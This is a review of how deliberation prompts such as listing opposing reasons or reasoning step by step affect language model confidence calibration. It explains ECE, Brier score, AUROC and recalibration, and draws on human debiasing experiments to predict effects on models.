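# Which Deliberation Prompts Improve or Harm Language Model Calibration

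## How calibration is measured and what a prompt can change

A language model can give a confidence along with an answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might answer "Canberra" with 95% confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower. Calibration matters whenever a person or a program uses the model's confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or look elsewhere.

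A deliberation prompt is an instruction to reason in a specified way before stating confidence. Psychologists gave such instructions to people, who also tend to be overconfident, long before anyone gave them to a model.

| Prompt | What the model writes before its confidence |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | The steps that lead to an answer |
| Supporting reasons | Why the chosen answer is right |
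| Opposing reasons | Why the chosen answer may be wrong |
| Alternatives | Other possible answers, often with a probability for each |
| Second look | A check of its own work, sometimes with a new answer |
| Base rate | How often events or answers of the same kind turn out true |
| Debate or peer review | A response to another model's argument or criticism |

Any of these may lower a model's average confidence. Whether that is an improvement depends on how confident the model was before and whether its confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

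### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. For multiple-choice questions, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that requests a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 25 means a random guess among four options. Any model can state its confidence this way, including commercial models whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. But the stated number is text like the rest of the reply, and it follows patterns in human writing, such as a preference for round numbers. On one test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%.

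A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. The token probability of an answer can serve as a measure of the model's confidence, but it covers only one wording of an answer that could be worded many ways. Developers also tune chat models on human ratings of their replies. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) noted that this shifts probability toward the answers people prefer, when it should match how often each answer is right.

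A third method is to ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling, and use the share of replies that agree as the confidence score. Tian and colleagues used ten samples per question, partly because closed models often don't reveal their token probabilities. The method multiplies the computation needed, and it gives a wrong answer full confidence if the model makes the same mistake every time.

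These methods can give very different figures for the same answer. Across five open models and four question sets, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The token score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether the stated or the token score was better calibrated. A general claim that one score is better therefore means little without the exact prompt.

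Deliberation makes token probability even harder to use. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare it with stated confidence, but found a problem. If the model's written reasoning includes "therefore the answer should be C", that text heavily biases the probability of the letter C in the answer slot upward, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Stated confidence does not have this mechanical bias, though the reasoning can sway it in other ways.

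### The measures

All the usual calibration measures use two numbers for each answer $i$: a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. In each bin $b$, which holds $n_b$ answers, one takes the difference between the mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and the share of right answers $\bar y_b$, and then averages the differences, weighting each by the size of its bin:

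$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar c_b-\bar y_b\right|$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that measure. For example, a model that states 90% confidence for half its answers and 30% for the rest, and is right 60% of the time in both halves, has zero overconfidence but an ECE of 0.30. ECE also depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

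The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

If an answer has a true chance $a$ of being right and the model states $c$, the expected score is $a(1-a)+(c-a)^2$. The second term is zero only when $c=a$, so the model gets its best expected score by stating the true chance. The first term is the remaining uncertainty, which shrinks when the model can tell which answers are almost certainly right and which are almost certainly wrong.

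AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, counting a tie as one half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

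AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 when confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model that stated 2% for every right answer and 1% for every wrong one would still score 1.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states 90% confidence every time. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The Brier score is the mean squared error, which is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, giving (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33. AUROC is 0.5 because every answer has the same stated confidence.

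If the model states 60% every time after a prompt for opposing reasons is added, ECE drops to zero and the Brier score to 0.24. AUROC is still 0.5, so the confidence scores don't help a user decide which forty answers to check. A chart of calibration error would not show this failure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero ECE but gives right and wrong answers identical scores.

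Suppose instead that the prompt leads the model to output 90% confidence for fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other fifty, of which 15 are right. ECE is zero again, but the Brier score is now 0.15. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties, which count half, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81. A user who checks only the low-confidence half will find 35 of the 40 errors.

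| Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 75% for all | 60 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all | 60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 45% for all | 60 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 90% for fifty, 30% for fifty | 60 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 90% for all | 70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The row for 45% shows how a prompt that only makes a model less confident can harm calibration. If a model already states a calibrated 60%, a prompt that lowers its confidence by 15 points raises ECE from zero to 0.15. The same reduction would cut ECE from 0.30 to 0.15 for a model that states 90%. An experimenter who tested only one of these models would miss that the prompt can improve or harm calibration, depending on the model's initial confidence.

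In the last row, the stated confidence is unchanged. A second look corrected ten wrong answers, and ECE improved because accuracy rose toward the stated confidence. A similar pattern appears across models of different sizes. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models and found that the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for each of them. The larger models were better calibrated because they were right more often.

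Changed answers also make Brier scores hard to compare. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25% has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better than the 0.24 of a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60%, even though the guesser is no more useful. ECE and the Brier score also don't have to move together, as Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. If the model in the example that sorts its answers stated 95% and 35% instead of 90% and 30%, its ECE would be 0.05, worse than that of the model that always states 60%, but its Brier score would still be far better.

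A prompt can shift all of a model's confidence scores, make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, or change the answers themselves, and it may well do more than one of these at once. Overconfidence and ECE reflect the shift, AUROC measures the separation, and accuracy reflects the change in answers, while the Brier score combines all three effects. If a trial reports only ECE, readers cannot tell whether the prompt helped the model find its errors or lowered its confidence in every answer.

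### Recalibration, the cheap rival

If a prompt only shifts a model's stated confidence, recalibration can do the same job by correcting the numbers afterwards. An evaluator collects stated confidences on a few hundred questions with known answers, fits a curve from confidence to the observed share of correct answers, and applies the curve to every later confidence. This leaves the model and its prompt unchanged and uses no extra tokens per question.

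Two common formulas work on the log-odds of the confidence, $\text{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and turn the result back into a probability with the inverse function $\sigma$:

$$\text{temperature scaling: } \hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)\qquad \text{Platt scaling: } \hat c=\sigma\!\left(a\,\text{logit}(c)+b\right)$$

Temperature scaling with $T$ above 1 moves every confidence toward 50% but never past it, so it cannot calibrate a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. Platt scaling has the extra term $b$, which moves all the confidences up or down together. Shen fitted both on 200 questions per task. For Gemma3-1B, a very small model that answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, the raw ECE was 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

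Shen also proves that a formula cannot change AUROC if it always turns a higher confidence into a higher confidence, because it keeps the answers in the same order and AUROC depends only on that order. Gemma3-1B's AUROC on those questions was 0.516, close to chance, both before and after Platt scaling. The scaling made its confidences accurate on average, but they were still nearly useless for choosing which answers to trust.

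The same thing happens with stronger models. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) recalibrated stated confidences from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 on a mixed test of 1,953 answers. Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.299 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.326 to 0.232, while AUROC stayed at 0.610. These results are very close to the step from 90% to 60% in the worked example. They would be hard to match for a deliberation prompt whose only benefit is a lower ECE.

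Recalibration needs questions with known answers, though perhaps not many. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports substantial improvement from 50 examples in mathematical question answering. The examples must resemble the questions to come. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Those temperatures change a stated 90% to about 91% on the science questions and 56% on TruthfulQA. A poor choice of method can make calibration worse. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), histogram binning, a cruder technique, raised one small model's ECE on a broad knowledge test from 0.176 to 0.232, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.026.

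This leaves two ways a deliberation prompt can be worth its extra tokens. It can raise AUROC or accuracy, which a formula of this kind cannot do, or it can improve calibration on unfamiliar questions for which nobody has a set of graded answers.

### How well calibrated models are now

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest of the recent tests and preregistered their main analyses. They gave six question sets to eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%, an overconfidence of nine points. On five of the six sets, the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the confidence rating, so the nine-point gap mostly describes models that had already deliberated a little. The study had no matching condition without reasoning, so it cannot show whether the reasoning helped calibration.

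The average obscures large errors in both directions. On logic puzzles from a law school admission test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 45%. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 98%. Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. This can mislead anyone who tests prompts, because a prompt that lowers every confidence estimate will tend to look good on a hard test and bad on an easy one.

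Because the question sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty but keeps the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. That stated probability can be compared with an actual probability calculated from US Social Security life tables, rather than with the outcome of a single death. The calculation multiplies the chance of surviving to each age in the window by the chance of dying at that age, then adds the results.

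For a window of one year either side, the average stated probability was 34%, but the actual probability was under 10%. For twenty years either side, the average stated probability was 81% and the actual probability was 92%. The five reasoning models in the study, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were much better calibrated than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, although their guesses were only slightly better. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

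Some of that advantage may come from memorized life-table values. An automated check found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values in about 71% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed almost no such signs, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were still lower than any chat model's. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two groups also differ in size and training.

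Newer models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. In 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Brier score, 0.103, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview after rounding, and an ECE of 0.069. It was underconfident on all four types of question, so a prompt that asks for more doubt could make its calibration worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model of the same generation, had a Brier score of 0.367 and an ECE of 0.344, mostly because it was severely overconfident. The same advice about prompts would therefore be wrong for one of these two models.

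On research problems the errors can be far larger. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, state a probability for each, and then attempt them. Its mean confidence on the 87 valid problems was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%), with proofs checked by computer. ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by stating 50% for every problem. Part of the gap comes from selection, because picking the problems a model rates as promising favors those it has overrated. Its confidence still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70.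 Stating 10% for every problem would have lowered the Brier score to about 0.09 but lost that ranking.

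## Experiments on people who list reasons for and against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) ran two experiments, reported in *Reasons for Confidence*, that much of the later work extends or disputes. They suspected that people are overconfident because they rely on evidence for the answer they favor and neglect evidence against it. If so, having people write down both kinds of evidence should improve their calibration.

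### Listing every reason

The researchers gave 73 paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Each person first answered ten questions by choosing an option and stating a probability between 50% and 100% that it was right. For ten more questions, the page had a two-by-two table for reasons for and against each option. People filled it with everything they could think of, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. They then chose an option and stated a probability. They spent about three minutes on each question. Five people left out probabilities or misused the scale, so the analysis covers the other 68.

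| Measure | Ordinary answers | After listing reasons | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 62.9% | 66.9% | No |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% | Yes |
| Overconfidence | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 | Yes |
| Calibration score (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 | Yes |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 | No |

Koriat and colleagues rated the second calibration score among the best they had ever seen. The improvement was about as large as the one from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's training course, in which people answered 200 questions per session and then saw how well calibrated they had been. The people who listed reasons got no feedback.

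The calibration score in the table is not the same as ECE. It is one of three parts that make up the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{knowledge}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_b n_b(\bar c_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_b n_b(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

The knowledge part depends only on $\bar y$, the overall share of right answers. The calibration part squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so a score of 0.022 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points, and 0.005 to about 7. Resolution is high when accuracy differs a lot between bins, for example when a person is right far more often at 90% confidence than at 60%. Of the study's measures, resolution is the closest to AUROC.

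By this formula, a little under half of the improvement in the Brier score came from better calibration, about a third from more right answers and about a quarter from higher resolution. Overconfidence fell by 6.3 points, 4.0 of them because people got more answers right. But neither the rise in accuracy nor the doubling of resolution was statistically significant. A real gain in resolution would be valuable because recalibration cannot produce one, but 680 answers in each condition were too few to show whether listing reasons helped people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

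Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice might have helped. The design also could not show which kind of reason made the difference.

### One supporting or opposing reason

To separate the two kinds of reason, the researchers recruited 200 more volunteers. Each answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For the next 30, they chose an answer, wrote down reasons, and then stated a probability. For each question, 66 people wrote the best supporting reason, 66 wrote the best opposing reason, and 68 wrote the best one of each.

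| Reason written | People analyzed | Share right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 66 | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Opposing | 55 | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009* |
| One of each | 68 | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

The asterisk marks the only statistically significant change. Supporting reasons had no measurable effect and did not raise confidence, which fell by 0.6 points. Koriat and colleagues suggest that people already think of supporting reasons when they judge how sure they are, so writing one down adds nothing, whereas an objection brings in evidence against their choice, which they tend to neglect.

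People also found objections hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people in the opposing group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The improvement in calibration was still significant with those eleven included.

This evidence is weaker than a one-line summary of the study would suggest, because the significant result is one of twelve tests and overconfidence did not fall significantly. Mean confidence dropped by 0.9 points in the opposing group, hardly more than in the supporting group. People who wrote one reason of each kind improved their calibration score by 0.006, as much as the opposing group, though their change was not significant. The researchers compared each group only with its own ordinary answers, so the experiment doesn't establish that an opposing reason works better alone than alongside a supporting one.

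The researchers nevertheless regarded the mixed group's result as a failure and tried to explain it. They noticed that the opposing reasons in this group often qualified the supporting reason or cast some doubt on it, and were seldom independent objections. They also suspected that the order of the steps might matter, because people in the first experiment had listed reasons before choosing an answer. To test this, they had 44 more people write one reason for each option and then choose. Calibration did not improve in this group either, though people could have silently chosen an answer before writing their reasons.

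The benefit does not seem to come simply from people taking the task more seriously when they write reasons. If it did, a supporting reason should have helped, and two reasons should have helped more than one, but neither happened. Practice is an unlikely explanation too, since the supporting group also answered the ordinary questions first and hardly improved. The authors concluded that working harder does little good unless the work goes into finding reasons against the answer. However, writing one supporting reason takes little effort. Nobody spent three minutes per question on supporting reasons alone, so effort may still have contributed to the larger benefit in the first experiment.

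In that experiment, the stronger a person rated the first reason for their chosen answer, the more confident they were, with a correlation of 0.66. The rated strength of the first reason against the answer had almost no correlation with confidence (−0.02), which seems odd if objections improve calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections makes people less confident in general, while the strength of the supporting reasons still determines which answers they trust most. If so, opposing reasons mostly lower confidence and do little to improve discrimination, and recalibration could have much the same effect.

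### When explaining a claim raises belief in it

Listing supporting reasons did not raise confidence in the 1980 study, but explaining a claim can raise belief in it under other conditions. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people had to explain why something might be true, or imagine it happening, before judging how likely it was. Doing so made them more confident that it was true. In one such experiment, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), students imagined Jimmy Carter winning the US presidential election. It tested whether imagining an event is enough by itself, because events seem more likely once they are easier to picture. In more recent work on explanation, Tešić and Hahn describe the rise in confidence as a consistent finding and note that people find some explanations,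 such as simple ones, more believable than others.

Koehler argues that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming that the claim is true and checking how plausibly it explains the evidence. That assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what further information they look for, which makes other possibilities seem less likely.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. In a typical explanation experiment, the experimenter picks the claim, often about a hypothetical future event on which the person has not taken a position. The volunteers in the 1980 study had just chosen their answers, so they had probably already considered why those answers might be true, and one more supporting reason would then change little. Koehler's account also implies that explaining the rejected answer should make it more believable and so lower confidence in the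 chosen one.

Explaining can also reduce confidence directly when the explanation is hard to give. Meyers, Budge and colleagues describe the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate their understanding of everyday things such as zippers and can discover the mistake by trying to explain how they work. This differs from defending a claim, because people easily notice gaps in their account of a mechanism, whereas almost anyone can find something to say for an answer to a two-option question.

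### Judging the alternative separately

If people neglect the alternative, how much overconfidence should that cause? McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, answered this with a simple model. Suppose that exactly one of two answers, X and Y, is right. Let $x$ and $y$ be the confidence a person would have in each if it were a separate true-or-false statement. The person's confidence in X when Y is the only alternative is then

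$$c=\frac{x}{(x+y)^w}$$

where $w$ is the weight the person gives to the alternative, from 0 to 1. If both answers seem 80% likely on their own, a person who gives the alternative full weight ($w=1$) is 50% confident in X. A person who ignores it ($w=0$) is 80% confident.

McKenzie ran the model on 9,801 combinations of $x$ and $y$. Overconfidence was zero when the alternative got full weight, 3.7 points when it got half weight and 11.8 points when it got none. Ignoring the alternative also reduced expected accuracy from 69% to 63%, because the simulated person accepted X whenever it seemed more than 50% likely, even if Y seemed more likely. But considering the alternative doesn't always lower confidence. If both answers seem only 20% likely on their own, giving the alternative full weight raises confidence in X from 20% to 50%.

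McKenzie also reanalyzed data from people who had learned to diagnose two invented illnesses, puneria and zymosis, from four symptoms. One group had learned to tell the two illnesses apart, and the other had learned to tell each illness from good health. Both groups then judged patients who had exactly one of the illnesses. When a patient had all four symptoms, which fit both illnesses equally well, the group that had learned the illnesses separately gave each one a probability of about 80%, for a total of 160%. Across all patients, this group was overconfident by 17.5 points and the other group by 12.5 points.

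In another experiment, half the people rated their confidence that a patient had puneria "rather than zymosis", while the other half answered a question that named only one illness. Naming the alternative reduced overconfidence from 20.9 to 13.8 points among people who had learned the illnesses separately. Among those who had learned to tell them apart, it fell from 15.7 to 12.8 points, which was not a significant change. McKenzie takes this to mean that the wording helps people who would otherwise neglect the alternative. The evidence for this is weak, because the two reductions did not differ significantly.

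Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, tried a stronger change. They propose that people quickly settle on the more familiar option, search their memory for an explanation of why it is true, and never try to explain the other one. To counter this, the researchers had some of their 184 students judge each option separately, as if they had seen no other, and give the probability that it was true, from 0% to 100%. They then divided the probability for the chosen option by the sum of the two. If a student gave 80% to the chosen option and 40% to the other, the result was 80/120, or about 67%.

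Compared with the usual method, separate judgments reduced confidence and overconfidence on 30 questions about personal finance, without a significant change in accuracy. Sieck and colleagues paired each right answer with either a more or a less plausible wrong one, and judging the options separately lowered students' confidence more when the wrong option was more plausible. This is more promising than a general drop in confidence, because plausible wrong options are more likely to mislead people. It is still indirect evidence of better discrimination, since the researchers did not report how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

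In a second experiment, with 141 students, one of three groups had to assume that each option in turn was true and write down why before giving its probability. This group was the least overconfident, and on some questions it was underconfident. Koehler's account would predict this result if explaining the rejected option makes it more believable. Confidence was again most sensitive to plausible wrong options in the group that wrote explanations, but this time the differences between groups were not significant.

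### How well the benefit holds up

Sieck and colleagues call the 1980 findings promising but cite two later attempts that had trouble reproducing them, by Fischhoff and MacGregor in 1982 and by Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka in 1992. Sieck's group suspects that people don't store knowledge as reasons for and against, so asking for such reasons disrupts their memory search. People who then struggle to find anything against their favored answer may even become more confident in it.

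Two of the original authors soon had doubts of their own. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) wrote that few methods had reduced overconfidence, and that the successful ones seemed "directive". People may have taken these methods as hints about how to respond, without gaining a better sense of how much they knew. A request for objections could easily work as such a hint, since it implies that the answer may be wrong.

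In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tested the technique outside the laboratory. They were encouraged by the 1980 result and by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), who had corrected social judgments by having people consider the opposite. The study followed 481 US lawyers with cases heading for trial. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case, such as an acquittal or a certain sum of money, and estimated the probability of achieving it. 212 of the lawyers first had to think of reasons why they might fail.

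Average confidence was 64.3% whether or not the lawyers were asked to list reasons. About 57% of the lawyers achieved their goals. Both groups were overconfident when their estimates were above 60%. Among lawyers who gave estimates below 45%, those not asked for reasons were underconfident and those asked were well calibrated, but these subgroups had only 38 and 27 members, respectively. Eighteen people in the reasons group gave no reason. The rest mostly named weaknesses in the case or the unpredictability of judges and juries.

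Lawyers preparing for trial have probably thought about such weaknesses already, so the instruction may have added as little for them as a request for supporting reasons did for the volunteers in 1980. The finding also may not carry over to factual questions, because lawyers need to appear confident professionally and these lawyers were predicting the results of their own work.

In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues returned to general-knowledge questions. They acknowledge that people tend to focus on evidence for the answer they favor, citing Hoch (1985) and the 1980 paper, but argue that people also overlook what they don't know. They compared two instructions. Under the first, a version of the classic instruction, people wrote two reasons supporting options they had rejected. Under the second, people named two pieces of missing information that would help them choose. For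 a question about which of four cars has the largest engine, someone might write "I don't know what a CX-5 is".

In a study of 254 students answering questions with four options, those who followed the classic instruction were about as confident as those given no extra instruction (61.4% compared with 61.1%), but they answered more questions correctly (44.2% compared with 37.6%). Their overconfidence was therefore lower, at 17.2 percentage points compared with 23.5, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

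In the next study, Walters and colleagues gave 250 adults two-option questions drawn at random from a very large pool, to guard against creating overconfidence by choosing tricky questions. Each person answered ten questions normally and ten with one of the instructions. Asking for reasons for the alternative lowered confidence slightly, from 68.0% to 66.0%, but did not increase the share of right answers as it had in the previous study. Overconfidence fell from 4.5 to 3.4 points, which was not a significant change. This classic instruction therefore seemed to improve answers in one study and lower confidence slightly in the other, but it did not clearly reduce overconfidence in either.

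In the second of these studies, asking people to think about missing information reduced overconfidence from 5.5 to 0.8 points without affecting accuracy. This reduction was larger than with the classic instruction, but not significantly so. The researchers also separated the topics on which people were normally overconfident from those on which they were well calibrated or underconfident. Thinking about missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on the overconfident topics but had little effect on the others, where underconfidence went from 2.6 to 3.9 points. The evidence that the effect depends on the kind of topic is still tentative, because the difference between the two kinds narrowly missed significance.

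### Asking for too many reasons

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many objections worked less well than listing a few. Their experiments tested hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once its outcome is known. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some read that the British had won and others that the Gurkhas had won. They then listed either two or ten ways the war could have turned out differently.

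In the first experiment, students who had to list two ways the other outcome could have happened gave it a 45% chance on average. Those who had to list ten came up with fewer than seven and gave it 24%. The second experiment included students who knew the outcome but listed nothing.

| Condition in the second experiment | Probability given to the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Outcome unknown | 48% |
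| Outcome known, nothing listed | 58% |
| Outcome known, two alternatives requested | 54% |
| Outcome known, ten alternatives requested | 68% |

Asking students to list ten alternative outcomes made their hindsight bias significantly worse than not asking for any, and asking for two did not significantly reduce it. The students found ten much harder to list than two, and the researchers think they took this difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other possible outcomes.

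Later experiments support that explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz (2003) had people list 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. Listing 12 again increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, Sanna, Schwarz and Small (2002) found a similar increase when people contracted their brow muscles, as people do when they concentrate, while thinking about other outcomes. The feeling of effort therefore seems to matter apart from the quality of the reasons.

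The difficulty of listing reasons might also affect overconfidence in an answer, which is different from hindsight bias. Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008), in *Information-Based and Experience-Based Metacognitive Judgments*, applied this idea to supporting reasons. In their study, 80 high-school students answered two-option questions, listed reasons for their answers and rated their confidence. Some listed as many reasons as they could, while the others had to produce the same number as a matched student in the first group. The researchers expected more reasons to go with higher confidence when students listed them freely, because a long list would mean that reasons came easily. They expected students with a quota to find a long list difficult and become less confident. On this theory, asking people for many supporting reasons could make them less sure, just as asking for many objections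 can make them surer.

### Predictions to test on language models

A language model may not share the habits that produced these results in people. It might consider objections without being told to, or accept any argument it has just written. The human studies are still useful because they predict different effects for instructions that look alike.

| Instruction to the model | Expected effect if models respond as people do |
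|---|---|
| Give a reason for the answer you chose | Little change in confidence |
| Explain why an answer picked by the experimenter is right | More confidence in that answer |
| Give a reason against the answer you chose | Better calibration for an overconfident model, with little change in AUROC |
| Make a case for each option and rate each separately | Lower confidence mainly where another option is plausible, and so higher AUROC |
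| Name information you are missing | Lower confidence mainly on topics where the model is overconfident |
| Give ten reasons against your answer | Higher confidence than after two reasons |

An experimenter could test the effort explanation by comparing opposing reasons with supporting reasons of the same length. If both improve calibration equally, the extra text may matter more than whether it supports or opposes the answer. Another condition could test whether the request works as a hint by telling the model that its answer may be wrong, without asking for reasons. If this lowers confidence as much as asking for opposing reasons does, then producing the reasons did not contribute to the drop.

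The prediction that listing ten objections will raise confidence is the hardest to carry over from people to language models, because in people the effect depends on the listing feeling difficult. A model may produce ten objections as fluently as two. Its confidence could still rise if most of the ten are weak and it treats their weakness as evidence for its answer. Experimenters would need to vary the number and quality of the objections separately to tell these explanations apart.

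They should also keep the chosen answer fixed in some conditions and let the model revise it in others. The classic instruction raised accuracy in one of the studies by Walters and colleagues and left it unchanged in the other, and an improvement in calibration means something different in each case. Finally, the test needs some questions on which the model is already underconfident, because an instruction that prompts doubt only where it is warranted should barely change confidence on those questions.

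## Prompts that make a model explain or defend its answer

People who wrote a supporting reason for their chosen answer hardly changed their confidence, while people who had to explain a claim picked by an experimenter came to believe it more. In most comparable research on language models, the model writes its reasoning before its answer rather than after it. This research also tends to measure the token probability of the answer, so its results may not apply to the confidence a model states.

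### Step-by-step reasoning on multiple-choice questions

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts on MMLU, a test of more than 15,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects. One prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. The other told the model to think step by step, consider at least three steps, and then give the letter. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose. They posted the paper in January 2025 and revised it in 2026, but the seven models they tested are older, and five have 11 billion parameters or fewer.

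After step-by-step reasoning, all seven models assigned a higher average probability to the letter they chose. Accuracy also rose, which would justify part of the increase. Better accuracy can't explain the whole increase, because the probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones.

| Model | ECE, all questions | Brier score, all questions | ECE where the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
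| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.51 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| LLaMA3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.53 → 0.50 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.28 → 0.22 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

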